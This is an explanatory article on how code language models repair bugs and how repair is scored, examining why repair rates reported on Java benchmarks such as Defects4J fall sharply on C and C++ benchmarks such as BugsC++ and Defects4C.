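# Automated bug repair by code language models: the drop from Java benchmarks to C and C++ projects

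## How a language model repairs a bug and how the repair is scored

Automated program repair fixes bugs without a person writing the code change. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a criterion of correctness, nearly always a test suite, and searches for an edit that makes every test pass. GenProg, which founded the field in 2009, mutated and recombined pieces of a program until a variant passed the tests. Later tools derived logical constraints from the tests and solved them, or tried templates of common fixes. Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly used code language models, which are large language models trained wholly or partly on source code. Such a model takes the faulty code as text and generates a replacement. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), since extended to September 2025, covers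 189 papers on the approach.

Much of that work measured success on bugs from Java programs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Defects4C*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on real C and C++ projects and found that the models repaired a far smaller share of the bugs. But a repair attempt can fail at several points, and the usual scores do not all count the same failures.

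### One bug from failing test to verdict

Take an invented C function that should return the last position of a number in an array, or −1 if the number does not occur:

```c
int last_index(const int *a, int n, int key) {
    for (int i = n - 1; i > 0; i--)
        if (a[i] == key) return i;
    return -1;
}
```

The programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=`, so the loop never checks position 0. A test that searches {7, 3, 5} for 7 should get 0 but gets −1. Three older tests still pass. They search {3, 5, 5} for 5, {3, 5} for the absent number 9, and an empty array.

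Repair starts with reproducing the failure. Someone has to fetch the faulty version, build it with the right compiler and libraries, and confirm that the same test fails every time, which is often harder than it sounds. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. Their JavaScript benchmark held 139 bugs of the kind they wanted, but they could use only 72 because the others could no longer be reproduced or had no relevant test.

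The next step is fault localisation, which is finding the file, function or line that must change. A common automatic method records which code each test executes and gives the highest rank to code that failing tests execute more often than passing ones. Many studies skip this step and tell the model where the bug is, which is called given localisation or, often, perfect localisation. At function level, the model receives `last_index` and has to find the faulty line. At line level, it is also told that the fault is in the `for` line. Campos and colleagues gave line-level locations by inserting the comment "TODO: Fix here:" above the faulty code.

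Repair scores can depend heavily on telling the model which function contains the bug. On 100 Java bugs, Campos and colleagues instead gave models the three functions that an automatic tool ranked as most suspicious. The share of single attempts that passed the tests fell from 19.0% to 2.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 10.3% to 2.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researcher then builds a prompt. Sun and colleagues began theirs with two example repairs, one of a greatest-common-divisor function and one of the shortest other bug from the same project. They then wrote the comment "// Buggy function", pasted in the function, and ended with "// Fixed function" for the model to continue. Wang and colleagues asked for a whole new function only when the fix touched scattered lines. When the fix was one line or one continuous block, they replaced the faulty code with a marker, showed the removed code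 separately and asked the model to fill the gap, which also reveals the bug's location. Changing the prompt can affect scores as much as changing the model. In the study by Campos and colleagues, adding the failing test and its error message raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 45.3% on the same Java bugs.

A language model usually picks its next word partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different patches. Campos and colleagues generated 15 patches per bug, and Sun and colleagues generated 200 for each bug from a real project. Suppose a model produces 15 patches for `last_index`. The compiler rejects two of them because they return a constant, `NOT_FOUND`, that the program never declares. Ten compile but fail at least one test. The remaining three pass all four tests, so each is a *plausible patch*.

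One of the three patches replaces `>` with `>=`, as the developer did. Another leaves the faulty loop alone and checks position 0 after it, which is clumsier but behaves identically. The last one puts that same check before the loop. Given {7, 3, 7} and the number 7, it returns 0 instead of 2, but no test contains such an array. In a survey of the field, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) attribute this problem to test suites, which only partly specify what a program should do. Researchers describe a patch that passes the tests but is still wrong as overfitting.

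The final step is therefore to review plausible patches by hand. A *correct patch* is a plausible patch that reviewers judge equivalent in behaviour to the developer's fix. In the study by Sun and colleagues, two authors inspected every plausible patch. This review is slow and depends on judgement. Campos and colleagues, who had about 195,000 patches to evaluate, assessed only plausibility, citing earlier research in which it correlated strongly with correctness.

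### Repair rate, precision and pass@k

Sun and colleagues report two scores, both of which count bugs and not patches. The *repair rate* is the share of all bugs that receive a correct patch. *Precision* is the share of plausibly patched bugs that are also correctly patched. If the plausible rate is the share of all bugs with at least one plausible patch, the three fit together:

$$\text{repair rate} = \text{plausible rate} \times \text{precision}$$

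On 255 Java bugs, for instance, the model DeepSeek-Coder produced plausible patches for 63 and correct ones for 44. Its plausible rate was 24.7% and its precision 69.8%, which multiply to a repair rate of 17.3%. Separating the two factors helps diagnose a low repair rate, which may mean that the model seldom produces patches that pass the tests, or that the patches that pass are often wrong.

Other studies report *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* sampled patches passes the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw *k* patches per bug and see whether any passes, but the result then varies a good deal from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, instead drew a larger number of samples *n*, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

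$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the probability that *k* samples, picked at random from the *n* without putting any back, all come from the failures. For `last_index`, *n* is 15 and *c* is 3. With *k* = 5 there are 3,003 ways to pick five patches and 792 ways to pick five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 792/3003, or about 0.74. With *k* = 1 the formula reduces to 3/15, or 0.20. If the benchmark held one other bug and all 15 patches for it failed, its pass@5 would be 0 and the average for the benchmark 0.37.

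Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 from the single-try rate of 0.20, as 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, gives a biased estimate. They also point out that pass@*k* is equivalent to having an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of *k* samples. Only a developer with a good test suite has something like that oracle.

In repair studies, pass@k counts plausible patches, so the overfitting patch for `last_index` raises it as much as the developer's own fix would. A pass@1 of 20% is therefore not equivalent to a repair rate of 20%. For their repair rates, Sun and colleagues give the model up to 200 tries and then judge its patches by a stricter standard.

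### Three collections of real bugs

*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) published 357 bugs from five open-source Java programs. Version 3.0.1 has 854 active bugs from 17 projects, including 174 from the Closure compiler and 106 from the Commons Math library. Each entry contains a faulty and a fixed version of the program, the patch between them, and at least one test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. The maintainers removed unrelated changes from the patches by hand, so a fix in Defects4J is often smaller than the commit it came from. The same commands fetch, compile and test any bug, whatever build system its project uses.

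*BugsC++*, a 2023 benchmark also written BugsCpp, copies that interface for C and C++. Its paper describes 209 bugs from 22 open-source projects. The benchmark's code repository, Suresoft-GLaDOS's *BugsCpp*, lists 214 bugs and one example entry. Thirty of them come from the static analyser Cppcheck, and 28 each come from the encryption library OpenSSL and the mapping library PROJ. According to Suresoft-GLaDOS's *Defects4cpp User Guide*, a user checks out the buggy or the fixed version of a project, then builds and tests it inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with the right compiler and libraries installed. Wang and colleagues object that some entries may not be real bugs.

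Defects4C, a benchmark for C and C++ that appeared in 2025, contains 248 bugs and 102 security vulnerabilities from open-source projects. Each entry consists of one function before and after the developer's fix, and tests that distinguish the two versions.

Studies usually test only a benchmark's *single-function bugs*, whose developer fix changes exactly one function, so that the model can receive and return a single function. A *single-hunk bug* is a single-function bug whose fix changes one continuous block of lines, and a *single-line bug* is one whose fix changes only one line. The bug in `last_index` is all three. Campos and colleagues count 471 of the 845 Defects4J bugs as single-function, 276 as single-hunk and 151 as single-line. Sun and colleagues kept 483 bugs from Defects4J and 106 from BugsC++, while Defects4C includes only single-function bugs by design. Published repair rates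 therefore leave out bugs whose fixes span several functions or files, which make up almost half of Defects4J.

Early research on automated bug repair favored Java largely because it was convenient. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, 51 papers used the Java benchmark Defects4J and four used ManyBugs, an older benchmark of C programs. Wang and colleagues attribute the field's focus on Java and Python to those languages' mature benchmarks. Most of the C and C++ alternatives came from student assignments and programming contests. ManyBugs used real projects, but it took a long time to compile and lacked a user-friendly interface. Researchers also keep using Defects4J because they need results on it to compare new tools with older ones.

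### What is different about C and C++

A compiler translates each C or C++ source file separately, and a linker then joins the results. Declarations that several files share, such as type names and function signatures, sit in header files, whose text a preprocessor pastes into each source file before compilation. A patch can therefore fail during compilation or linking, and a function's meaning can depend on text in another file. Suppose `last_index` had declared its counter as an `index_t`, and a header defined `index_t` as an unsigned integer, a type with no negative values. The condition `i >= 0` would always hold, so after 0 the counter would wrap around to a huge number and the loop would read far outside the array. The developer's fix would be wrong, and a model given only the function would lack the information needed to detect the error.

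Macros also make code depend on distant text. A macro is a name that the preprocessor replaces with other text before the compiler runs. It can look just like a function call, and its definition can change with the build settings.

C programmers also allocate and free memory themselves. C++ library types automate part of this work, while Java reclaims unused memory automatically and checks every array access. When a C or C++ program reads outside an array or uses memory it has already freed, the result is *undefined behaviour*, which means the language standard places no requirement on what happens next. A faulty patch could therefore pass a test in C that it would fail in Java. For example, if a patch changes the loop condition to `i >= -1`, searching {3, 5} for 9 in Java would raise an exception at position −1, and the test would fail. In C, the program would probably read the memory just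 before the array, find that it is not 9, and return −1 as the test expects.

Wang and colleagues list low-level memory handling and undefined behaviour among the distinct challenges of repairing C and C++. By their classification, memory errors make up 72 of the 102 vulnerabilities in Defects4C but only 20 of the 248 ordinary bugs. Most of the rest are wrong conditions, wrong calls or variables, and badly ordered logic, which also occur in Java programs.

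Of the three languages, only C++ has templates. A template is code written without specifying a particular type, and the compiler generates a separate version for each type the program uses with it, so a mistake may appear only when a distant file uses the template with a particular type. C++ also has overloading, in which several functions share a name and the compiler chooses among them by their argument types. Java allows this too, but C++ extends it to operators, so even `a == b` may run code that a programmer wrote elsewhere.

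### One function or a whole repository

The `last_index` example is *function-level repair*, in which the model gets the faulty function and returns a new one. Some studies let it try again with feedback. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues returned compiler and test errors to the model for up to three turns per attempt and ten attempts per bug, but they still chose which function it worked on.

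*Repository-level issue resolution* starts from a bug report and the whole codebase. The report might describe only a symptom, such as search missing the first item in a list, without naming a function or file. An agent, which is a language model that uses tools to search, edit and run code over many steps, has to find `last_index`, work out what is wrong, fix it and submit a patch. Zhang and colleagues date the first repair papers with this kind of input to 2024. The usual score is the *resolved rate*, the share of issues for which the submitted patch passes the benchmark's tests. As with pass@1, a passing patch need only be plausible, but an agent can also fail on a bug because it never opened the right file.

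## The drop from Defects4J to C and C++ projects

An early comparison of Java and C found no clear drop. In *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022) tested nine models on bugs from Defects4J and from ManyBugs, the older C benchmark. They could reproduce only 91 of the 185 bugs in ManyBugs, and only 39 bugs had a fix within a single function. The best model, Codex, received the whole faulty function and had 200 tries per bug. It correctly repaired 7 of the 39 C bugs (18%), compared with 63 of 255 (25%) and 49 of 228 (21%) in two sets of Java bugs.

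When the researchers also showed Codex which hunk to replace, it did better in C than in Java. It repaired 12 of 23 C bugs (52%), compared with 62 of 154 (40%) and 56 of 159 (35%) in the two Java sets. But these C samples are tiny. Two more repairs among the 39 bugs would have raised the C rate to 23%, between the two Java rates for the same test.

### Four models on Defects4J and BugsC++

Sun and colleagues published a larger comparison in June 2025, using four freely available models from 2023 and 2024. Three specialise in code: Meta's CodeLlama-7B, BigCode's StarCoder and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The fourth, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, is general-purpose. The number before the "B" in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. StarCoder has 15.5 billion.

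For every bug, each model received the faulty function without the location of the faulty line and generated 200 patches from the two-example prompt. The table gives the number of correctly repaired bugs, with the repair rate in brackets.

| Model | Defects4J 1.2 (255 bugs) | Defects4J 2.0 (228 bugs) | Both Java sets (483 bugs) | BugsC++ (106 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 40 (15.7%) | 34 (14.9%) | 74 (15.3%) | 5 (4.7%) |
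| LLaMA-2-13B | 19 (7.5%) | 18 (7.9%) | 37 (7.7%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| StarCoder | 42 (16.5%) | 44 (19.3%) | 86 (17.8%) | 3 (2.8%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 44 (17.3%) | 50 (21.9%) | 94 (19.5%) | 6 (5.7%) |

The average repair rate fell by more than three quarters, from 15.1% on Defects4J to 3.5% on BugsC++. Each model's rate fell by between 7 and 15 percentage points. Changing the projects within Java made much less difference. The second Java set comes largely from projects that the first does not include, yet no model's repair rate differs by more than five points between the two. However, the same maintainers prepared both Java sets in the same way, so the similar repair rates may partly reflect how they chose and cleaned the bugs.

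Generating more patches per bug would probably not have closed the gap. Within the first 30 tries, CodeLlama, LLaMA-2 and StarCoder each found all but one of their correct patches, and DeepSeek-Coder found 77% of its correct patches. Sun and colleagues therefore cut the number of patches per bug to 30 in their later experiments.

Training on code seems to have mattered more than size. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 trained further on code, beat the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on all three sets of bugs. DeepSeek-Coder has almost five times as many parameters as CodeLlama but repaired only four more bugs in Defects4J 1.2.

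### How certain the gap is

A repair rate measured on 106 bugs is only an estimate of how a model would do on similar bugs in general. The Wilson interval expresses that uncertainty, and it works better for small counts than the usual plus-or-minus margin. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ bugs, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

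where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. DeepSeek-Coder's 94 repairs out of 483 give an interval of about 16% to 23% for Java. Its 6 out of 106 give about 3% to 12% for C and C++. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The same is true of the other three models, although for LLaMA-2 the intervals come within half a percentage point of each other.

The size of the gap is much less certain. DeepSeek-Coder's repair rate was 3.4 times as high on Java as on C and C++, but a 95% interval for that ratio runs from roughly 1.5 to 7.6. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because these calculations treat bugs as independent, while bugs from the same project may be easy or hard for the same reasons. The four models' results are not independent evidence of the gap either, because all four models attempted the same 106 bugs. The BugsC++ counts are also too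 small to rank the models, since DeepSeek-Coder repaired only one more bug than CodeLlama.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to models' limited ability to generalise across programming languages. Their main example is a C++ bug that none of the models repaired, although it closely resembles one in Defects4J. The C++ function is more than three times as long as the Java one, so the example could equally well show the effect of function length.

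### How Defects4C was built

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published a second test of C and C++ repair, using a benchmark they built. They collected commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from 2015 to 2023 from popular open-source projects on GitHub. They kept only commits whose messages contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", then filtered them in stages.

| Requirement | Commits left |
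|---|---|
| The message contains a bug-related word | 38 million |
| The commit is still available, is not a duplicate and changes C or C++ code | 9 million |
| It changes exactly one function, and the project has a test suite | 76,000 |
| At least one test fails before the change and passes after it | 3,785 |
| Human reviewers confirm that it fixes a bug | 248 |

A Java test is often named after the function it checks, but C and C++ projects seldom follow that convention. So to find the relevant tests, the researchers ran each project's tests on the code before and after the change and kept those that went from failing to passing. According to the Defects4C website, the Clang compiler could not reliably identify where C++ functions start and end without their header files, so the team used a parser that does not need them. They then built each project in its own Docker environment, with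 compiler settings from the project's own build scripts.

Human reviewers accepted fewer than 7% of the 3,785 candidate commits, even though each had a bug-related message and a test that the change made pass. Some of the rejected commits added new features or changed the output format. Others had vague messages that did not match the code, or the project later undid them. The reviewers often disagreed in the first round, when their Cohen's kappa was 0.48 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.70 in the second round, after they refined their criteria, and to 0.88 in the third.

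The researchers found the 102 vulnerabilities by tracing known security flaws in a public catalogue to 14,488 commits. Of these, 249 changed a single function and had a test suite, and 102 had a test that exposed the flaw. The reviewers rejected none of the 102. The 350 bugs and vulnerabilities come from 41 projects.

This selection probably makes Defects4C easier than C and C++ repair in general, because it leaves out fixes that span several functions, fixes that change both a function and its declaration in a header, and bugs that no test detects.

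### What the models repaired in Defects4C

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from the same period, counting a bug as repaired if a patch passed the tests. They first tried *single-round repair*, in which the model answers the prompt without any feedback. When each model gave only its most likely answer, GPT-4 scored highest, repairing 9.0% of the bugs, although its patches had passed the tests for 93% of a set of bugs from programming contests. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed at 8.5%, and half of the models scored zero.

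More attempts changed the results a great deal. CodeLlama-Instruct-7B, a version of CodeLlama that Meta trained to follow instructions, had these scores:

| Measure | Score on Defects4C |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 4.8% |
| pass@10 | 20.5% |
| pass@100 | 45.7% |

The researchers obtained these scores at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and so how much its patches vary. At a temperature of 0.2, the patches were more alike, and pass@100 was only 24.9%. The number of attempts can also change which model scores best. At 0.8, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher than CodeLlama-Instruct-7B at pass@1, with 7.1%, but lower at pass@100, with 38.9%.

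Some bugs are much harder for the model than others. If each attempt had a 4.8% chance of repairing any given bug, 100 attempts at each bug would repair more than 99% of them. The model repaired 45.7%, so it must have succeeded repeatedly on some bugs and almost never on many others.

The pass@100 of 45.7% does not show that C and C++ bugs are easier to repair than Java bugs, although it is higher than any repair rate Sun and colleagues measured on Java. Pass@k does not exclude wrong patches, and for most bugs the prompt showed the model exactly which code to replace, whereas Sun and colleagues identified only the function.

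Wang and colleagues then tested seven of the models in conversation, with up to ten attempts and 30 patches per bug. GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama-Instruct-7B did best on ordinary bugs, each repairing 27 of 248 (10.9%). Phind-CodeLlama-34B, another descendant of CodeLlama, did best on vulnerabilities, repairing 7 of 102 (6.9%). Success depended heavily on the kind of bug. GPT-3.5-Turbo repaired 13 of 66 bugs with faulty conditions but only 3 of 87 with badly organised logic.

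GPT-4 repaired 5 bugs and 5 vulnerabilities. The researchers had limited it to two attempts to save money, so this result does not establish whether it was better or worse than the models given ten.

The conversational results are also surprisingly low next to the single-round ones. When GPT-4 always gave its most likely answer, it passed the tests for 9.0% of the benchmark in a single round but repaired only 9 of the 350 faults (2.6%) in conversation, even though feedback should have given it extra chances. CodeLlama-Instruct-7B scored 20.5% with ten unaided tries but repaired only 27 of 350 (7.7%) with up to 30 guided ones. A somewhat higher temperature in the conversational test might explain part of CodeLlama's difference, but not GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues do not explain either difference, and their conversational scores may understate what the models could do.

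### A looser comparison with Java

Wang and colleagues compared those conversational scores with Java results they copied from Xia and Zhang's *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023), rather than running the Java bugs themselves. Xia and Zhang had introduced ChatRepair, the conversational method that Defects4C's experiment adapted. Both experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and told the model where the bug was.

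The two benchmarks sort their bugs differently, however. In the Java study the categories are nested, so the 255 single-function bugs include all 154 single-hunk bugs, which include all 80 single-line bugs. In Defects4C each fault belongs to only one category, so the "function" category contains only the 46 faults whose fixes are scattered across a function. These are likely to be the hardest to fix. The last column of the table gives the Defects4C scores recalculated with nested categories.

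| Extent of the developer's fix | Defects4J 1.2, ChatRepair | Defects4C, as published | Defects4C, nested categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 57/80 (71.3%) | 17/125 (13.6%) | 17/125 (13.6%) |
| One hunk | 79/154 (51.3%) | 11/179 (6.1%) | 28/304 (9.2%) |
| One function | 76/255 (29.8%) | 0/46 (0%) | 28/350 (8.0%) |

When the categories match, the largest contrast, 29.8% for Java against zero for C and C++, becomes 29.8% against 8.0%. The comparison is still uneven in one respect that favours C and C++, because ChatRepair had to rewrite the whole function for all 255 Java bugs, while most of the 350 C and C++ faults came with the exact lines to replace.

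The scoring also favoured C and C++. Xia and Zhang inspected the patches by hand and counted only correct ones. Wang and colleagues counted any patch that passed the tests, so a stricter count could only have lowered the Defects4C scores.

ChatRepair was also allowed more tries on the Java bugs, up to 200 for a single-line or single-hunk bug and 100 for a single-function bug, compared with 30 in Defects4C. In a separate experiment on the 80 single-line bugs, with one example repair in the prompt, ChatRepair needed about ten tries on average to find a patch that passed the tests. Thirty tries would probably have been enough for many of its successes, so the difference in limits may matter less than it seems.

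ChatRepair's model also started with more information. Its first prompt contained an earlier fix from the same project, along with a failing test's name, the line that failed and the error message. In Defects4C, models saw error messages only after a failed patch. These details helped ChatRepair somewhat. It found passing patches for 64 of the 80 single-line bugs with them and 55 without them.

The benchmarks also differed in composition. The Defects4C scores in the table include the 102 vulnerabilities, and GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded on only one of them in this experiment. On the 248 ordinary bugs alone, it scored 10.9% rather than 8.0%. The models may also have differed, since Xia and Zhang used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Wang and colleagues do not specify their version.

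One of ChatRepair's own baselines, in which Xia and Zhang ran GPT-3.5-Turbo without test details, feedback or conversation, makes a fairer Java comparison. It correctly repaired 41 of the 80 single-line bugs (51%) and 45 of the 255 single-function bugs (18%). On Defects4C, with feedback and a more lenient count, the corresponding scores were 13.6% and 8.0%. Removing much of ChatRepair's advantage therefore leaves a gap, but at function level it shrinks to a factor of about two. Neither the comparison with ChatRepair nor the one with its baseline reliably estimates how much harder the C and C++ bugs were, because the number of attempts differed and the conversational scores on Defects4C may be too low.

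### What stayed the same in the BugsC++ comparison

The comparison by Sun and colleagues is better evidence of a drop because they ran the same models with the same procedure on both benchmarks. It does not isolate the effect of the programming language, since the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

They held constant:

- the four models, without any extra training for either benchmark
- the design of the prompt, although the second example was always another bug from the same project and so varied in content and length
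- the budget of 200 patches per bug
- the localisation, which identified the faulty function but not the line
- the standard of correctness and the two reviewers who applied it.

They did not hold constant:

- the length of the faulty functions
- the projects, which differ in purpose and coding style and in how much a function depends on code elsewhere
- the test suites, which determine how many wrong patches reach the reviewers
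- the models' familiarity with the bugs. Defects4J had been public since 2014 and BugsC++ only since 2023, so the models had more opportunity to see the Java bugs and their fixes in training.

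## Whether the programming language itself causes the drop

Others besides Sun and colleagues blame the change of language for the drop. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, a survey of code generation and translation, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that the best models come close to human experts in Python and Java but do much worse in C, C++, Rust, OCaml and Lua. They attribute this gap to a few popular languages having more public code, tutorials and answered questions.

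A language could lower repair rates in several ways. Models may have trained on less C++ than Java, or on plenty of C++ code but few C++ bug fixes. Fixes in C and C++ may require kinds of edits that models make badly. Or an edit that looks reasonable may break rules about memory and types that Java doesn't have. These explanations predict different failures. A model that had trained on too little C++ should do badly even on short C++ programs, while a model that mishandles memory should do worst on memory bugs.

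### How much C and C++ the models trained on

BigCode published a full breakdown of StarCoder's training data in *StarCoder* (2023). The data covers 86 programming languages, and the table below gives the relevant shares.

| Language | Files | Volume | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 20.1 million | 86.9 GB | 11.3% |
| Python | 12.9 million | 60.4 GB | 7.9% |
| C | 8.5 million | 53.9 GB | 7.0% |
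| C++ | 6.4 million | 48.9 GB | 6.4% |
| C and C++ together | 14.9 million | 102.8 GB | 13.4% |

StarCoder's training data contained 62% as much C as Java and 56% as much C++, so the two together exceeded Java. The combined figure is more relevant if a model learns much about C++ from reading C, which shares much of its syntax. The split between C and C++ is approximate because BigCode sorted files by extension alone, and many C++ projects use the same `.h` extension for headers as C projects do. But C++ was not scarce by either measure, and StarCoder's repair rate on Defects4J was still six times its rate on BugsC++.

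Other collections of code have a similar or larger proportion of C and C++. In *The Stack* (2022), which describes the source of StarCoder's data, Java (271 GB) and C (222 GB) are among the four largest languages. *CodeGeeX* (2023) describes a model whose training text was 28.5% C++, 16.0% Java and 6.7% C. In the corpus behind *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023), C++ and Java are among the seven most common of 14 languages, while Rust and Lua are among the seven least common. So the survey by Jiang and colleagues groups C++ with languages that are much rarer in training data.

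The amount of text is only a rough guide to what a model can do with a language. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) offers a more direct check, reporting how well many models write short functions in 18 languages. Three of those models are the same as, or closely related to, models in the BugsC++ comparison.

| Model | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15B | 30.6% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 51.2% | 43.8% |
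| CodeLlama-7B | 26.4% | 28.2% |

Two of the three models did better in C++, and CodeLlama scored less than two points worse. A lack of basic C++ ability therefore does not explain their poor results on BugsC++.

The models could still have had little practice repairing C++ code. The closest thing to repair practice in StarCoder's training data is 7.7 million Git commits, which made up 4.2% of the total. BigCode's table does not break these commits down by language. BigCode also kept only commits that changed a single file, which excludes any fix that changes both a C++ source file and its header. Java has no header files, so this rule may have removed more C++ fixes than Java ones. The shares in the table are therefore evidence against a shortage of C++ code, but they give little indication of whether C++ fixes were scarce.

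### The same student programs in C and Java

Isolating the effect of language requires testing a model on the same bugs in two languages. Sun and colleagues came close to this. IntroClass, a benchmark from 2015, contains bugs from students' solutions to six small C assignments. IntroClass-Java, from 2016, translates those programs into Java while keeping their structure and behaviour. Sun and colleagues took 297 single-function bugs in each language and gave each model 30 tries per bug, with one example repair in the prompt.

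| Model | Correct in C | Correct in Java | Precision in C | Precision in Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 135 (45.5%) | 125 (42.1%) | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| StarCoder | 72 (24.2%) | 68 (22.9%) | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 59 (19.9%) | 51 (17.2%) | 90.8% | 98.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 16 (5.4%) | 5 (1.7%) | 94.1% | 100% |

All four models repaired slightly more bugs in C than in Java, by 4 to 11 bugs, and for the three code models chance could easily explain the difference. The results still rule out a large advantage for Java. DeepSeek-Coder's repair rate in Java was 0.93 times its rate in C, with a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 1.11. On real projects, its rate in Java was 3.4 times its rate in C and C++. The interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the bugs are independent and the programs come from only six assignments, but a corrected interval would have to be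 far wider to include 3.4.

On the real projects, the models did better on Java than on C and C++. On the student programs, only their precision was better in Java, by between four and seven points, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the models consistently did better on Java. Across the four models, a bug received a passing patch but no correct one in 20 cases in C and 4 in Java. StarCoder also tended to reach its correct Java patches after fewer tries. Higher precision helps a developer who has to check each patch, but it did not make up for the smaller number of Java bugs that received a passing patch.

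The student programs are a limited stand-in for C++ software. They are tiny and written in C, so they cannot test templates, overloading or classes. They probably also involve little memory management and few dependencies on code in other files. Both sets had been public for years, so the models may have trained on some of the solutions. The translation could also have made the Java versions harder to repair, since a program that keeps the structure of its C original may not look like typical Java. The experiment therefore shows only that the models can repair simple code in C syntax.

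A second comparison pairs Java with Python. ConDefects, a benchmark from 2023, contains failed submissions to the Japanese contest site AtCoder. Sun and colleagues chose 563 contest tasks that had faulty submissions in both languages and randomly picked one per language for each task, so the two sets cover the same tasks with different bugs.

| Model | Correct in Java | Correct in Python |
|---|---|---|
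| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 127 (22.6%) | 121 (21.5%) |
| StarCoder | 75 (13.3%) | 79 (14.0%) |
| CodeLlama-7B | 50 (8.9%) | 46 (8.2%) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 7 (1.2%) | 9 (1.6%) |

No model's repair rate differs by more than about one point between the languages. StarCoder's training data contained 44% more Java than Python by volume, but the model repaired slightly more Python bugs. Within this range, the amount of training text seems to matter little for repairing short programs.

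### The same languages in contest programs and real projects

Repair rates change much more when the language stays the same and the kind of program changes. Before testing models on Defects4C, Wang and colleagues tested some of them on two older sets of C and C++ bugs from programming contests. CodeFlaws has 3,900 bugs from the contest site Codeforces, and DebugBench uses problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site. The scores are for a single attempt.

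| Model | CodeFlaws | DebugBench | Defects4C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.0% | 74.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 94.0% | not given | 8.5% |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 91.0% | 16.4% | 4.0% |

GPT-4 repaired 93% of the bugs in one set of C and C++ programs, but its repair rate was 84 points lower on real projects in the same languages. The first result shows that it can handle the syntax and common operations of C and C++, so its failures in real projects must have other causes.

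The exact size of that fall is less certain. CodeFlaws dates from 2017 and its programs come from a public site, so models may have memorised some of the fixes. CodeLlama's scores also suggest that CodeFlaws is unusually easy or familiar, because it scored only 16.4% on DebugBench, the other contest set. But even on DebugBench, both models with a published score scored several times higher than on Defects4C.

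Repair rates fell much more from small student programs to real projects in C and C++ than in Java. DeepSeek-Coder's rate fell from 45.5% on the C assignments to 5.7% on BugsC++, but only from 42.1% on the Java assignments to 19.5% on Defects4J. CodeLlama's fell from 19.9% to 4.7% in C and C++, but only from 17.2% to 15.3% in Java. The models had more tries and a second example repair on the real projects, but this was true in both languages.

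This pattern is hard to explain by a general weakness in C, which should have appeared in the assignments too. Language may still have a narrower effect, with the difficult features of C and C++ mattering only in large projects. Headers, macros, templates and hand-written memory management are rare in student exercises but common in codebases such as OpenSSL. However, longer functions in BugsC++ or the models' greater familiarity with Defects4J could produce the same pattern. LLaMA repaired 7.7% of the bugs in Defects4J but only 1.7% of the Java assignments, which hints at some such factor, since real projects would normally be harder to repair than student exercises.

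### Memory rules and kinds of edits

Wang and colleagues sorted the bugs in Defects4C by cause, which allows a rough test of whether memory rules are the main obstacle. If they were, models should repair a smaller share of memory errors than of other bugs. In the conversational experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama-Instruct-7B each repaired 3 of the 20 memory errors among the ordinary bugs (15%) and 24 of the other 228 (10.5%). Without the memory errors, each model's score would have fallen slightly, from 10.9% to 10.5%.

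The vulnerabilities in Defects4C, most of which are memory errors, were harder to repair, but the results don't show that memory errors were harder than the other vulnerabilities either. Phind-CodeLlama-34B, the best model on this set, repaired 5 of the 72 memory errors (6.9%) and 2 of the other 30 vulnerabilities (6.7%). GPT-4 repaired 4 of the 72 and 1 of the 30. With so few repairs, a moderate difference in either direction could go unnoticed.

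A more basic weakness of this test is that the categories describe the original bug, not the knowledge needed to fix it. A model might fail to correct a wrong condition because it does not account for a pointer that can be null at that point, but Wang and colleagues would still count the bug as a faulty condition. The category scores therefore make it unlikely that memory bugs cause the drop, but they do not show how often memory rules cause models to fail on other bugs.

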